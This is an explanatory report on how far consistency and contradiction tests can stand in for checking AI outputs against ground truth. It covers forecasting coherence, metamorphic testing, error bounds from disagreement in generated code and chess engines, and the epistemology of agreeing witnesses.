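# Contradictions and errors in AI outputs: when consistency tests can stand in for checking the truth

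## What a consistency test measures and what counts as an error

A consistency test puts related questions to an AI system and checks whether the answers could all be correct together, without needing an answer key. Suppose a language model gives the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning a coming US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, gives the Democratic candidate 60% as well. At most one of them can win, so the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 120%. At least one forecast is therefore too high, and we can tell this before anyone votes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how one might judge forecasts years before the events.

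The 120% total doesn't show whether the Republican figure is too high, the Democratic one is, or both are. A model that gave 80% and 20% would pass the test even if it had picked the wrong favourite. Still, people use such tests because the truth is often not yet known (forecasts), disputed (court judgements) or too hard for the people checking to work out (the moves of a chess engine stronger than any human). How far the tests can replace checking the truth depends on what they measure, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

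### The terms

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of "consistency", and some definitions that contradict one another. In this report, a system is consistent on a set of questions if its answers are related to each other in the way the correct answers must be. For example, a model is consistent if it says that Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn and that the Matterhorn is lower than Mont Blanc. It would be just as consistent if it got both comparisons backwards.

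Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the system by an observed outcome, a proof check, a test suite or an expert's label. For the election, it is the official result. An error is an answer that differs from ground truth, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

One outcome rarely refutes a probability forecast, since candidates with a 60% chance of winning should still lose four times in ten. Calibration therefore compares stated confidence with frequency over many claims. If a model gives 100 claims a 70% probability each, about 70 should turn out true. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If a model gives each party a 60% chance and the Republican wins, the forecasts are off by 0.4 and 0.6, and the mean of their squares,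 0.16 and 0.36, is 0.26. Giving each party 50% would have scored 0.25 whichever of them won.

The 60% pair was wrong even before the vote, because no probability distribution could assign 60% to both parties. The pair lacks probabilistic coherence, which means a bettor could lock in a profit against it. Paleka and colleagues require a relation that holds for every possible outcome and also for any forecast that handles the uncertainty correctly. The pair violates such a relation, so at least one of the two numbers must differ from the one a correct forecaster would give.

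AUROC measures how well a detector distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The detector gives each answer a suspicion score, for instance based on how much the model's repeated answers to the same question disagree. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks four in five such pairs correctly. A detector based on disagreement will fall below 0.5 if the model's wrong answers are more consistent than its right ones.

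### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave these tests a common form. Take inputs x₁ to xₙ whose correct answers y₁ to yₙ are unknown. The tester needs a rule: if some relation P holds between the inputs, then a relation Q must hold between the correct answers. The test is whether Q also holds between the answers of the model f:

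P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the election case, P is that the two questions are about rival candidates for the same office, and Q is that the two probabilities add up to at most 1.

If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, because Q would hold if they were all correct. We can't tell from the violation alone which answer is wrong, though many overlapping checks can establish a minimum number of errors. Satisfying Q doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, since Q can hold even when all of them are wrong.

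Q can require two outputs to be equal. For example, rotating a chessboard that has no pawns and no castling rights leaves the game unchanged, so an engine should value both boards equally. Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed the winning chances given by Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, by up to 69%. Q can also require outputs to follow an order, as when forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record time should not rise from one year to a later one. In other cases, Q is an equation linking several outputs. Paleka and colleagues list ten relations for forecasts, including that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both.

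All of this depends on the rule being true, and testers sometimes get rules wrong. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a classifier that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the label unchanged. The same rule would be false if the classifier used a five-star scale. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *LLMORPH (2026)*, which describes a testing tool, includes a manual check of 937 reported violations, in which between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task.

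A consistency test should also allow for some noise. A model that puts a candidate's chances at 48% on one run and 50% on the next violates strict equality, but few people would reject it for that. Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency as a failure only if it is at least about as large as giving two rival parties chances of winning that add up to 110%.

### Where the method comes from

Software testers had this problem long before language models. Barr, Harman and colleagues' 2014 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is that many programs have no such procedure, often because people wrote them to find answers they did not know. One old remedy is the pseudo-oracle, a second program that another team writes independently so that testers can compare the outputs. With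 more versions, testers can decide which output to accept by vote.

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new test cases from ones a program had already passed. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if the links run both ways, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the lengths.

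Another of their examples shows why a correct answer should be followed by further tests. A faulty search routine looks for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports the sixth place. When it searches for the neighbouring values, 18 and 40, it fails to find either.

Zheng and colleagues argue from a review of 93 studies that language models make the oracle problem worse, because many tasks have several acceptable answers and the output changes from run to run. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier work and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. In one failure, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence did not settle the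 matter, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second sentence did follow. The two answers contradicted each other, but "neutral" was correct.

### What a test can vary

The simplest consistency test repeats the same question and changes only the random draw. A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so asking a question fifty times may produce several different answers. The share of answers that match is the sample agreement, which many papers call self-consistency. Low agreement suggests that the model is guessing. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models (2025)* formally sets out the reasoning behind the test, which is that correct answers agree with each other more than wrong ones do. This is often true. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves (2026)*, AI agents that took nearly the same steps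 on every repeat of a task were right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where the steps varied. However, task difficulty explains part of that gap, and on hard tasks the gap reversed for three of the four models.

A model can repeat an answer because of a fault, not only because the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists several such faults: a memorised shortcut, a common misconception, and a preference for one position in a list of options. The same fault affects every new sample, so resampling does not expose it.

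Rewording the question can reveal some of these. Shuffling the options exposes a preference for the first one, and paraphrasing or translating the question exposes dependence on a keyword. Fluri and colleagues sent identical forecasting questions four times to check whether their paraphrase test was only picking up random variation. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

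When the correct answer is known, paraphrasing a question can also show whether a model lacks the knowledge or recalls it unreliably. *Same Question, Different Answers (2026)* treats one correct answer among the paraphrases as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge. This is reasonable for free-form answers, where guesses are rarely correct, but far too lenient for multiple choice, because someone guessing independently on five versions of a four-option question gets at least one right 76% of the time.

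Logically related questions demand more than rewordings because the model has to make an inference. They can expose faulty inference, and facts that a model gets right in one setting and wrong in another. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) compared the two kinds of question. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original question and a passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of cases. For contrapositives, which turn "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the figure was 72.4%. A contradiction may therefore arise because the follow-up question is harder. A model that gives the wrong answer to "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" may still know that cats are mammals.

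Gu and Chen report that GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.9% accuracy on the original questions and 60.3% on "family consistency". Despite its name, the second score measures correctness, because a family of five questions counts as consistent only if all five answers match the labels. A model whose five answers were all wrong but logically compatible would fail. The gap between the two scores does imply real contradictions, because in those 38.6% of families the model answered the original question correctly and at least one reformulation incorrectly, and those answers contradict each other.

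Some tests check whether a model applies the same standard when it writes and when it judges. Having a coding agent review its own patch, for example, makes sense only if it does. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ask a model to produce something with a stated property and then ask the same model whether the result has that property. The model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then have to answer it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ten models averaged 0.89 when asked for a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one. Such tests miss a false belief that the model applies both times, so a model that is wrong about how two drugs interact will write a false example and then approve it.

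Finally, a tester can put the same question to a different model, much as with the pseudo-oracle, which can catch faults peculiar to one system. The inference is weaker here, because a disagreement shows that one of the models is wrong, but not necessarily the one under audit. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found that the forecasting errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found more overlap in errors among more accurate models, so using better models may not help.

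### Four cells

An answer can be right or wrong, and it can be consistent or inconsistent with related answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) sorts answers to finance exam questions into the four resulting categories. It counts an answer as consistent if agreement across altered versions of the question is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Right | Wrong |
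|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Reliable answer | Consistent error: no contradiction appears |
| **Inconsistent** | Right answer that clashes with another | Error that the test can flag |

A ground-truth audit checks whether answers are correct, while a consistency audit, which has no ground truth to work with, checks only whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose two systems are each consistent on 90 questions out of 100, but one is wrong on 1 of those 90 and the other is wrong on 30. Both would get the same result on a consistency audit.

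Outputs in the inconsistent row do limited damage because the flag prompts someone to check them. GPT-4's correct "neutral" is in that row, and reviewing it takes some time but could recover the right answer. Anyone who uses consistency in place of ground truth accepts the whole top row, including the consistent but wrong outputs in the top right cell. Whether the substitution is safe depends on how many of these errors there are. In Zhang and colleagues' data, they made up about 60% of all errors.

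More varied checks can reduce the number of errors that a consistency test misses. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may do so under every paraphrase, and may also deny that the capital is Canberra. But if asked where the Australian parliament sits, it may say Canberra, which conflicts with its earlier answers. Whether it does depends on what else the model has learned. Without labels, nobody can count the errors that pass every check tried so far.

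A consistency score doesn't show how many answers are consistent but wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs (2025)* compared accuracy with consistency across paraphrases. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, where the more consistent models tended to be wrong more often.

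## What a contradiction proves

Because every contradiction contains at least one wrong answer, counting contradictions gives a minimum error rate.

### The error floor

Let E be the chance that a model's answer is wrong, and let I be the chance that two of its answers to the same question differ. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call I the model's incoherence and prove that it is at most twice the error rate. The proof takes two lines:

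1. If two answers differ, then the first is wrong, or the second is, or both are.
2. So I ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = E + E = 2E.

Dividing by two gives E ≥ I/2, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. This holds even if the two answers are not independent. If they come from two different models, I/2 is a lower bound on the average of the two error rates. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, had already used disagreement between two trained classifiers as a lower bound on error.

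Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 yes/no questions, each in two equivalent forms, and gets contradictory answers to 12 of them. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, because either "yes" or "no" must be right. So at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 6%. Now suppose the model also answered six other questions wrong both times. Those pairs agree, so the auditor doesn't see their 12 errors, and the true error rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. The contradictions alone don't rule out a rate as high as 94%, because all 88 agreeing pairs could be wrong, which would bring the total to 188 errors.

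When a question has more than two possible answers, both answers in a contradictory pair can be wrong. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital once and Melbourne the next time is wrong twice, but the contradiction alone proves only that at least one answer is wrong.

Asking the same question more times can increase the minimum number of errors that a contradiction proves. If ten answers split seven to three, at least three are wrong, since only one of the two groups can be right. For numerical answers, the gap between them also shows how large the error must be. If a model gives two values for the same quantity that differ by 10, at least one of them is off by 5 or more.

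Contradictions can also appear in orderings. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to compare items two at a time, for example by date. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one of the three comparisons is wrong. The smallest number of comparisons that must change to remove every such loop is a lower bound on the number of errors. Finding that number is computationally hard in general, so Lin and colleagues approximate it. Their approximation can be too high, so it is a reasonable score for comparing models but not a guaranteed minimum number of errors.

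### Why the floor is not an estimate

It is tempting to go further and work out the actual error rate from the disagreements. Suppose a model answers every yes/no question wrongly with probability e, independently each time. Two answers differ if the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round, so the disagreement rate is

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

If the auditor observes 18% disagreement, the error rate e could be 10% or 90%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in both cases. Making every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right doesn't change which answers agree, so more sampling can't distinguish the two cases. Consistency tests have the same limit with orderings, because a completely reversed timeline contains no loops and is therefore still consistent.

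To choose 10% over 90%, the auditor needs some outside reason to think the model does better than chance, such as a good score on similar questions with known answers. That score would be weaker evidence if the new questions were about popular misconceptions, where a model might well do worse than chance.

Even narrowing the error rate to two values requires every question to be equally hard. A model that guesses on 36 questions out of 100 and always repeats a fixed answer on the other 64 will also disagree with itself 18% of the time, because its guesses differ half the time. The guesses add 18 points to its error rate and the fixed answers add between 0 and 64, so the total could be anywhere from 18% to 82%.

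The problem also arises with human annotators. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example in which an annotator who mislabels 20% of cases and one who mislabels 10% produce the same pattern of labels, because the true answers occur in different proportions. Both do better than chance, so an auditor who knew only that could not tell which annotator they had. Adding a second annotator doesn't generally solve this, because two sets of yes/no labels supply three independent frequencies and there are five unknowns: how common "yes" really is, and each annotator's error rate on the true yeses and on the true noes.

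In some settings, disagreement has closely matched error. AIhub's *assessing generalization of sgd via disagreement* (2022) reports that two classifiers trained on the same data disagreed on new examples at a rate close to their error rate. The bound doesn't guarantee this match, since it allows disagreement anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. An auditor who wants to rely on such a match has to confirm it against ground truth for the kind of system and question being audited.

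### Programs that disagree

Valentin and colleagues tested their bound on code written by 16 language models, which were among the leading code generators of mid-2025. The tests used 426 short Python tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, all with reference solutions. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran the programs on about 1,000 inputs, made by altering the test inputs supplied with the tasks, and measured how often two randomly chosen programs gave different outputs. Separately, they measured error by comparing the programs with the reference solution.

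Code suits the method because a computer can check exactly whether two programs return the same value for an input. With prose, a person or another model has to judge whether two paragraphs give the same answer, and that judge can be wrong. No general procedure can establish that two programs agree on every possible input, so agreement is always provisional, but a single differing output proves that at least one of them is wrong.

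On average, programs disagreed at least once on 69% of the MBPP tasks where a model had made errors, and on 66% of those in HumanEval. Whenever programs disagreed, at least one of them differed from the reference, so there were no false positives. The published version, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), gives the same overall figure of about two-thirds.

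Errors were less frequent but still common on tasks where no programs disagreed. The mean error rate on MBPP was 30% over all tasks and 19% on those without disagreements. On HumanEval, the rates were 11% and 5%.

The detection rate varied widely between models. The table shows results for five of them on HumanEval. The floor is half the disagreement rate, and the last column gives the share of faulty tasks on which programs disagreed.

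| Model | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Error floor | Faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 28% |

The test worked best on the weakest model and worst on the two with the lowest error rates. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate as the Claude models, but its faulty tasks were more than twice as easy to detect because its programs varied more. For Claude 4 Opus, the test's lower bound on the error rate was about a nineteenth of the real rate.

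More variation in the samples improves detection. Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.2 to 1, and detection on MBPP rose from 54% to 81%. Generating 50 programs per task instead of ten raised it from 72% to 81%. Two programs were enough to detect 40%.

The study also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks they solved without any errors, and again by how many they solved without any disagreements. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means an identical order. Valentin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reliably replace reference solutions for evaluating models. This is reasonable for roughly ranking models that differ widely in ability, but riskier when two models are close. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick's programs disagreed less often than DeepSeek-Coder R1's (6.8% against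 8.1%) but were wrong more often (29.8% against 22.9%).

### When every sample has the same bug

The undetected tasks include those where all ten programs make the same mistake. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of an MBPP task of finding the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that return the largest number, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. Given a list containing 3, 7.5 and a word, every program would return 7.5 and fail. The disagreement rate is zero, as it would be if all the programs were correct.

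Richter and Papadakis found such unanimous failures on between 3% and 32% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. More samples reduce the number, but only where the model's programs vary. If one program in a hundred behaved differently, an auditor would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of about 300 samples per task at over $391 for 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten. If all 300 agreed, the auditor would know that the model almost always writes a program with this behaviour, but not whether the behaviour is right.

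Programs from different models share faults too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. In about 66% of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions only from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Knight and Leveson had found the same problem decades earlier among programs that people wrote independently.

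The formula 2e(1 − e) can be badly misleading in practice because it assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, whereas a model that has misread a task will usually misread it again. Asking for a different kind of output doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), a model wrote a faulty program and then a formal condition for checking the result. The condition followed the same flawed algorithm, so the program passed.

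### Equivalent chess positions

Most chess positions, unlike benchmark tasks, have no reference solution. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero in an essentially deterministic setup, so random variation can't explain the differences they found in its output for equivalent positions.

Besides rotating and mirroring boards without pawns, they swapped the two players' pieces and the side to move, which should not change the outlook for the player to move. They also checked whether the engine's valuation stayed the same after a forced move, since playing the only legal move does not change a player's prospects, and after the engine's recommended move. They applied the board symmetries to 200,000 artificial positions and the other checks to 400,000 positions from master-level games.

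Leela expresses the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Equivalent boards received values more than 0.1 apart on 6.1% of the artificial positions, and more than 0.5 apart on 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In each of those 180, at least one valuation must have been off by more than 0.25, an eighth of the scale, even though the engine is superhuman. On the positions from real games, swapping the players produced gaps above 0.5 less than 0.01% of the time.

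Letting the engine search more positions before answering made it more consistent, but only gradually. With eight times as much search, the share of recommended moves that shifted the valuation by more than 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%.

The number of contradictions also depends on how hard the tester looks. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest gaps, and found up to nine times as many serious failures as with random sampling. This is useful for finding faults, but the resulting percentage is a minimum error rate only for the positions the algorithm selected. It doesn't measure how often the engine misjudges positions in ordinary games.

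Consistency and strength can be only loosely connected, as tests of a second engine, Stockfish, show. Fluri and colleagues tested one version that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by experts. They gave each enough search to play about as well as Leela, which took far more search for the rule-based version. When they swapped the players, the neural version's valuations moved by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions, compared with 1.4% for the rule-based version. They then cut the rule-based version's search to the neural version's level. This made it much the weaker player, but its failure rate on this check was 4.5%, almost the same as the neural version's. It did much worse on rotated and mirrored boards, at 12.4% against 3.6%. Swapping the players can't reveal a mistake that an engine makes in the same way from both sides of the board.

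### False alarms

The bound holds only if the two answers really can't both be right. Four things commonly break this condition.

The questions may not be equivalent. Fluri and colleagues asked models to forecast whether armed conflict between the United States and China would lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. A paraphrase asked about at least 100 "casualties", a word that in military usage includes the wounded. A model that gives the second event a higher probability may be responding correctly to a difference the tester overlooked. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and acknowledge they may have missed some unsound ones. Their recommended-move check is also only approximate. A game becomes a little less uncertain with each move, so they disregard small shifts.

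A question may also have several acceptable answers. Two route planners can return different routes of the same length, and both can be right. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems because they allowed multiple valid outputs. Another solution is to compare only what must match, which for the route planners is the length.

Ambiguous instructions cause a similar problem. If half of a model's programs for the mixed list had returned the largest integer and half the largest number, each half would have followed a sensible reading of the task, and the disagreement would have been due to a fault in the instructions. Valentin and colleagues' report of no false positives depends on their assumption that each task has a single correct program, and they list ambiguous descriptions and faulty reference solutions as threats to their results. Ambiguity also doesn't always produce disagreement.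 When Richter and Papadakis used deliberately vague, incomplete or contradictory versions of the MBPP tasks, all ten programs still behaved identically on 50–73% of them.

Finally, the evidence may have changed between the two answers. An assistant with web access may name one tournament leader in the morning and another in the evening, and be right both times. An answer can also change the facts. A published forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, which would justify a higher estimate of the risk the next day. Testers can avoid most of these changes by asking both questions at the same time, in separate conversations and with the same sources.

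False alarms lower the minimum error rate that contradictions can prove. If three of the 12 contradictory pairs in the earlier example turn out not to be equivalent, only nine errors are certain, and the minimum falls from 6% to 4.5%.

Sometimes checking the pairs doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about whether a right answer exists. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) discusses a dataset in which human experts chose the better of two chatbot replies and agreed about 80% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer, 20% disagreement would mean the experts were wrong at least 10% of the time on average. But some pairs may have no better reply, and logic alone can't decide between these explanations.

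### Which answer is wrong

An auditor who finds a genuine contradiction still has to find the error. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chances at 0%. The first valuation, the recommendation and the second valuation can't all be right, but the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. It led the testers to this position, and they then used their knowledge of chess to see that the rook move was a blunder, because it allows White to force checkmate.

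Without such knowledge, the usual remedy is to side with the majority. Lin and colleagues did this for orderings by finding a sequence that fits most of a model's comparisons and reversing the rest. They report that this can recover the true order when errors are rare. When errors are more common, the repaired sequence can be consistent but still wrong. In their birth-date example, the majority order puts David and Diana the wrong way round.

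## When agreement is evidence of truth: the argument in epistemology

Siding with the majority makes sense only if agreement is evidence of truth. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long argued about when it is. The debate grew out of a regress. If every belief needs a reason, and that reason is another belief that needs its own, it is unclear where justification could start. Foundationalists reply that some beliefs have support, such as experience, that doesn't come from other beliefs. Coherentists reply that beliefs justify each other by fitting together, so none has to come first.

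The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that most modern coherentists accept that a belief is true only if it matches the world, and don't think that truth consists in coherence. They therefore need to explain why beliefs that fit together should be more likely to match the world.

Coherence in this debate means more than consistency. "Paris is in France" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither supports the other. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed in 1946 that a set of statements is coherent if each becomes more probable when we assume the rest are true. One such set is that a suspect was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day.

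### The argument from agreeing witnesses

Lewis asks us to imagine "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". His argument has five steps:

1. Each witness's report makes the story at least slightly more probable.
2. The witnesses arrive at their reports independently.
3. Each could have told any of a great many false stories, so witnesses who were wrong would be unlikely to tell the same one.
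4. If the story is true, their agreement is much less surprising.
5. So the agreement can make the story highly probable, even if no single report did.

Lewis compares a false agreement to drawing the one white marble from a very large number, several times in succession.

Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), thought the argument worked without the first step. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth* (Olsson 2002) describes him as holding that when enough independent witnesses agree, truth-telling becomes the only available explanation, even if no report is credible by itself. This mattered to BonJour because he was arguing against foundationalists, who hold that some beliefs have credibility of their own.

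BonJour extended the argument from witnesses to a person's whole system of beliefs. Hauptli (2013) sets out its two premises in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*. People constantly acquire beliefs they haven't inferred from anything, such as what they see when they look up, and any of these could clash with what they already think. The first premise is that if the system still stays coherent and stable for a long time, this needs an explanation. According to the second, the best explanation is that the world causes these beliefs and the system roughly matches it.

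### Novels, rival systems and contact with the world

A novel can be highly coherent, perhaps more so than reality, and still be untrue. Lewis agreed, which is why he required reports to be independent. A novelist makes the parts of a story fit together, so their coherence is not evidence that the story is true. If reports didn't have to be independent, liars could create evidence for a story by agreeing on it beforehand.

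Many equally coherent systems can also contradict each other. At most one of them can be entirely true, so coherence alone gives no reason to pick any of them. The completely reversed timeline in the previous section, which contains no loops, is a small example.

A third objection is that coherence is only a relation between beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be coherent without any contact with the world. BonJour tried to answer this by requiring a justified system to include observational beliefs and the belief that these are mostly reliable. But a system can include the belief that it receives observations without receiving any. BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, accepted that rival systems could each include such beliefs about themselves. He gave up pure coherentism, though he still expected coherence to play a major part in the correct theory.

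The objections do little to weaken Lewis's more modest view that, when witnesses have some contact with the crime, coherence adds to the credibility they already have. How much it adds is a question for probability theory.

### The witness calculation

Suppose the police have ten suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty, and no reason to suspect any one more than another. Each witness names the culprit 80% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to name any of the other nine. A witness names John.

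Before anyone speaks, the odds that John is guilty are 1 to 9. If he is guilty, the witness names him with probability 0.8. If he is innocent, the witness names him with probability 0.2/9, or about 0.022, because there are nine wrong people to choose from. The report is therefore 36 times as likely if John is guilty, and it multiplies the odds by 36:

- One witness: 1/9 × 36 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.
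- Two independent witnesses: 1/9 × 36 × 36 = 144, so the odds are 144 to 1, a probability of 99.3%.

If the second witness copies the first, the second report is certain to match the first whether or not John is guilty, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability of his guilt stays at 80%. If both witnesses guess at random, each report multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 10% even when they agree.

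The next table gives the probability that John is guilty after two witnesses have named him, under various assumptions.

| The two witnesses | Probability that John is guilty |
|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independent | 99.3% |
| Same, but the second copies the first one time in ten | 96.5% |
| Same, but the second copies half the time | 87.6% |
| Same, but the second always copies | 80% |
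| Each right 20% of the time, independent | 36% |
| Both guess at random | 10% |
| Each right 5% of the time, independent | 2.4% |

If the second witness copies the first even one time in ten, the chance that the agreed name is wrong rises from 0.7% to 3.5%. Enough weak witnesses can be convincing, as Lewis thought. If six independent witnesses who are each right only 20% of the time agree on a name, the probability that it is right rises to 93.5%. If witnesses do worse than chance, their agreement on John makes him less likely to be guilty.

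The result also depends on which wrong suspects the mistaken witnesses name. With two suspects instead of ten, agreement between the two 80% witnesses would make it 94.1% likely that they are right, since a mistaken witness has only one wrong person to name. But if there are ten suspects and one of them, James, is a notorious burglar whom every mistaken witness names unless he is the culprit, then two independent witnesses who name James leave only a 64% chance that he did it. The witnesses haven't spoken to each other, but they share a misconception about who commits burglaries.

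### Credibility and independence

The calculation relies on two conditions. Let A be the claim that John is guilty, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two reports that he is.

- **Individual credibility:** each report alone makes the claim more probable, so P(A | E₁) > P(A), and likewise for E₂.
- **Independence:** once we know whether the claim is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other. So P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds if A is false.

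Reports that are independent in this sense can still be related. Olsson points out that if one partly reliable witness names John, we should expect the next to name him too, because John is now more likely to be guilty. Independence rules out any further connection between the reports, such as a conversation between the witnesses.

Together the conditions guarantee that agreement raises the probability that what the witnesses say is true. Without credibility, independent agreement does not raise it. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different claims that support each other. At least on these definitions, the result settles the dispute between Lewis and BonJour in Lewis's favour.

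Huemer later found a way around his own proof. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism*, which summarises his 2011 article, he weakens the independence condition. He requires only that, once the first witness has named John, the second is more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Suppose that if John is guilty, a coin toss decides whether both witnesses name him or both stay silent, and if he is innocent, it decides which one of them names him. One report alone is then no evidence either way. Two reports together prove his guilt, but so does silence from both. Huemer avoids this kind of result by also redefining what it means for a single report to lack credibility. The new definitions are consistent, but a coherentist would still have to show that real sources of belief fit them.

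Lewis also thought we don't need to know how credible the witnesses are, as long as they have some credibility. Olsson rejects this, and the table shows why. Two independent witnesses agree completely in both the 99.3% row and the 36% row, so we can't determine which figure applies from the degree of agreement alone.

### Adding beliefs to make a set more coherent

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different problem in 1994, about sets of beliefs. Merricks (1995) quotes their example in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*. A detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, including a motive and several witnesses. However, another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin and that this witness saw the twin.

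The belief about the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent because it explains the alibi, but it is also one more belief that could be false. Suppose the original beliefs have a 60% chance of all being true, and the belief about the twin is 90% likely if they are. The larger set then has a 54% chance of all being true. Klein and Warfield conclude that coherence is not truth-conducive, meaning that a more coherent set isn't necessarily more likely to be true.

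Merricks replies that we usually care about particular beliefs. The belief that Dunnit is guilty becomes more probable once the detective comes to believe that a twin explains the alibi, even though the detective is now more likely to be wrong about something. Similarly, when a chatbot supports its answer with ten extra facts, the answer may be more credible than it would be alone, even though the whole reply is more likely to contain a mistake.

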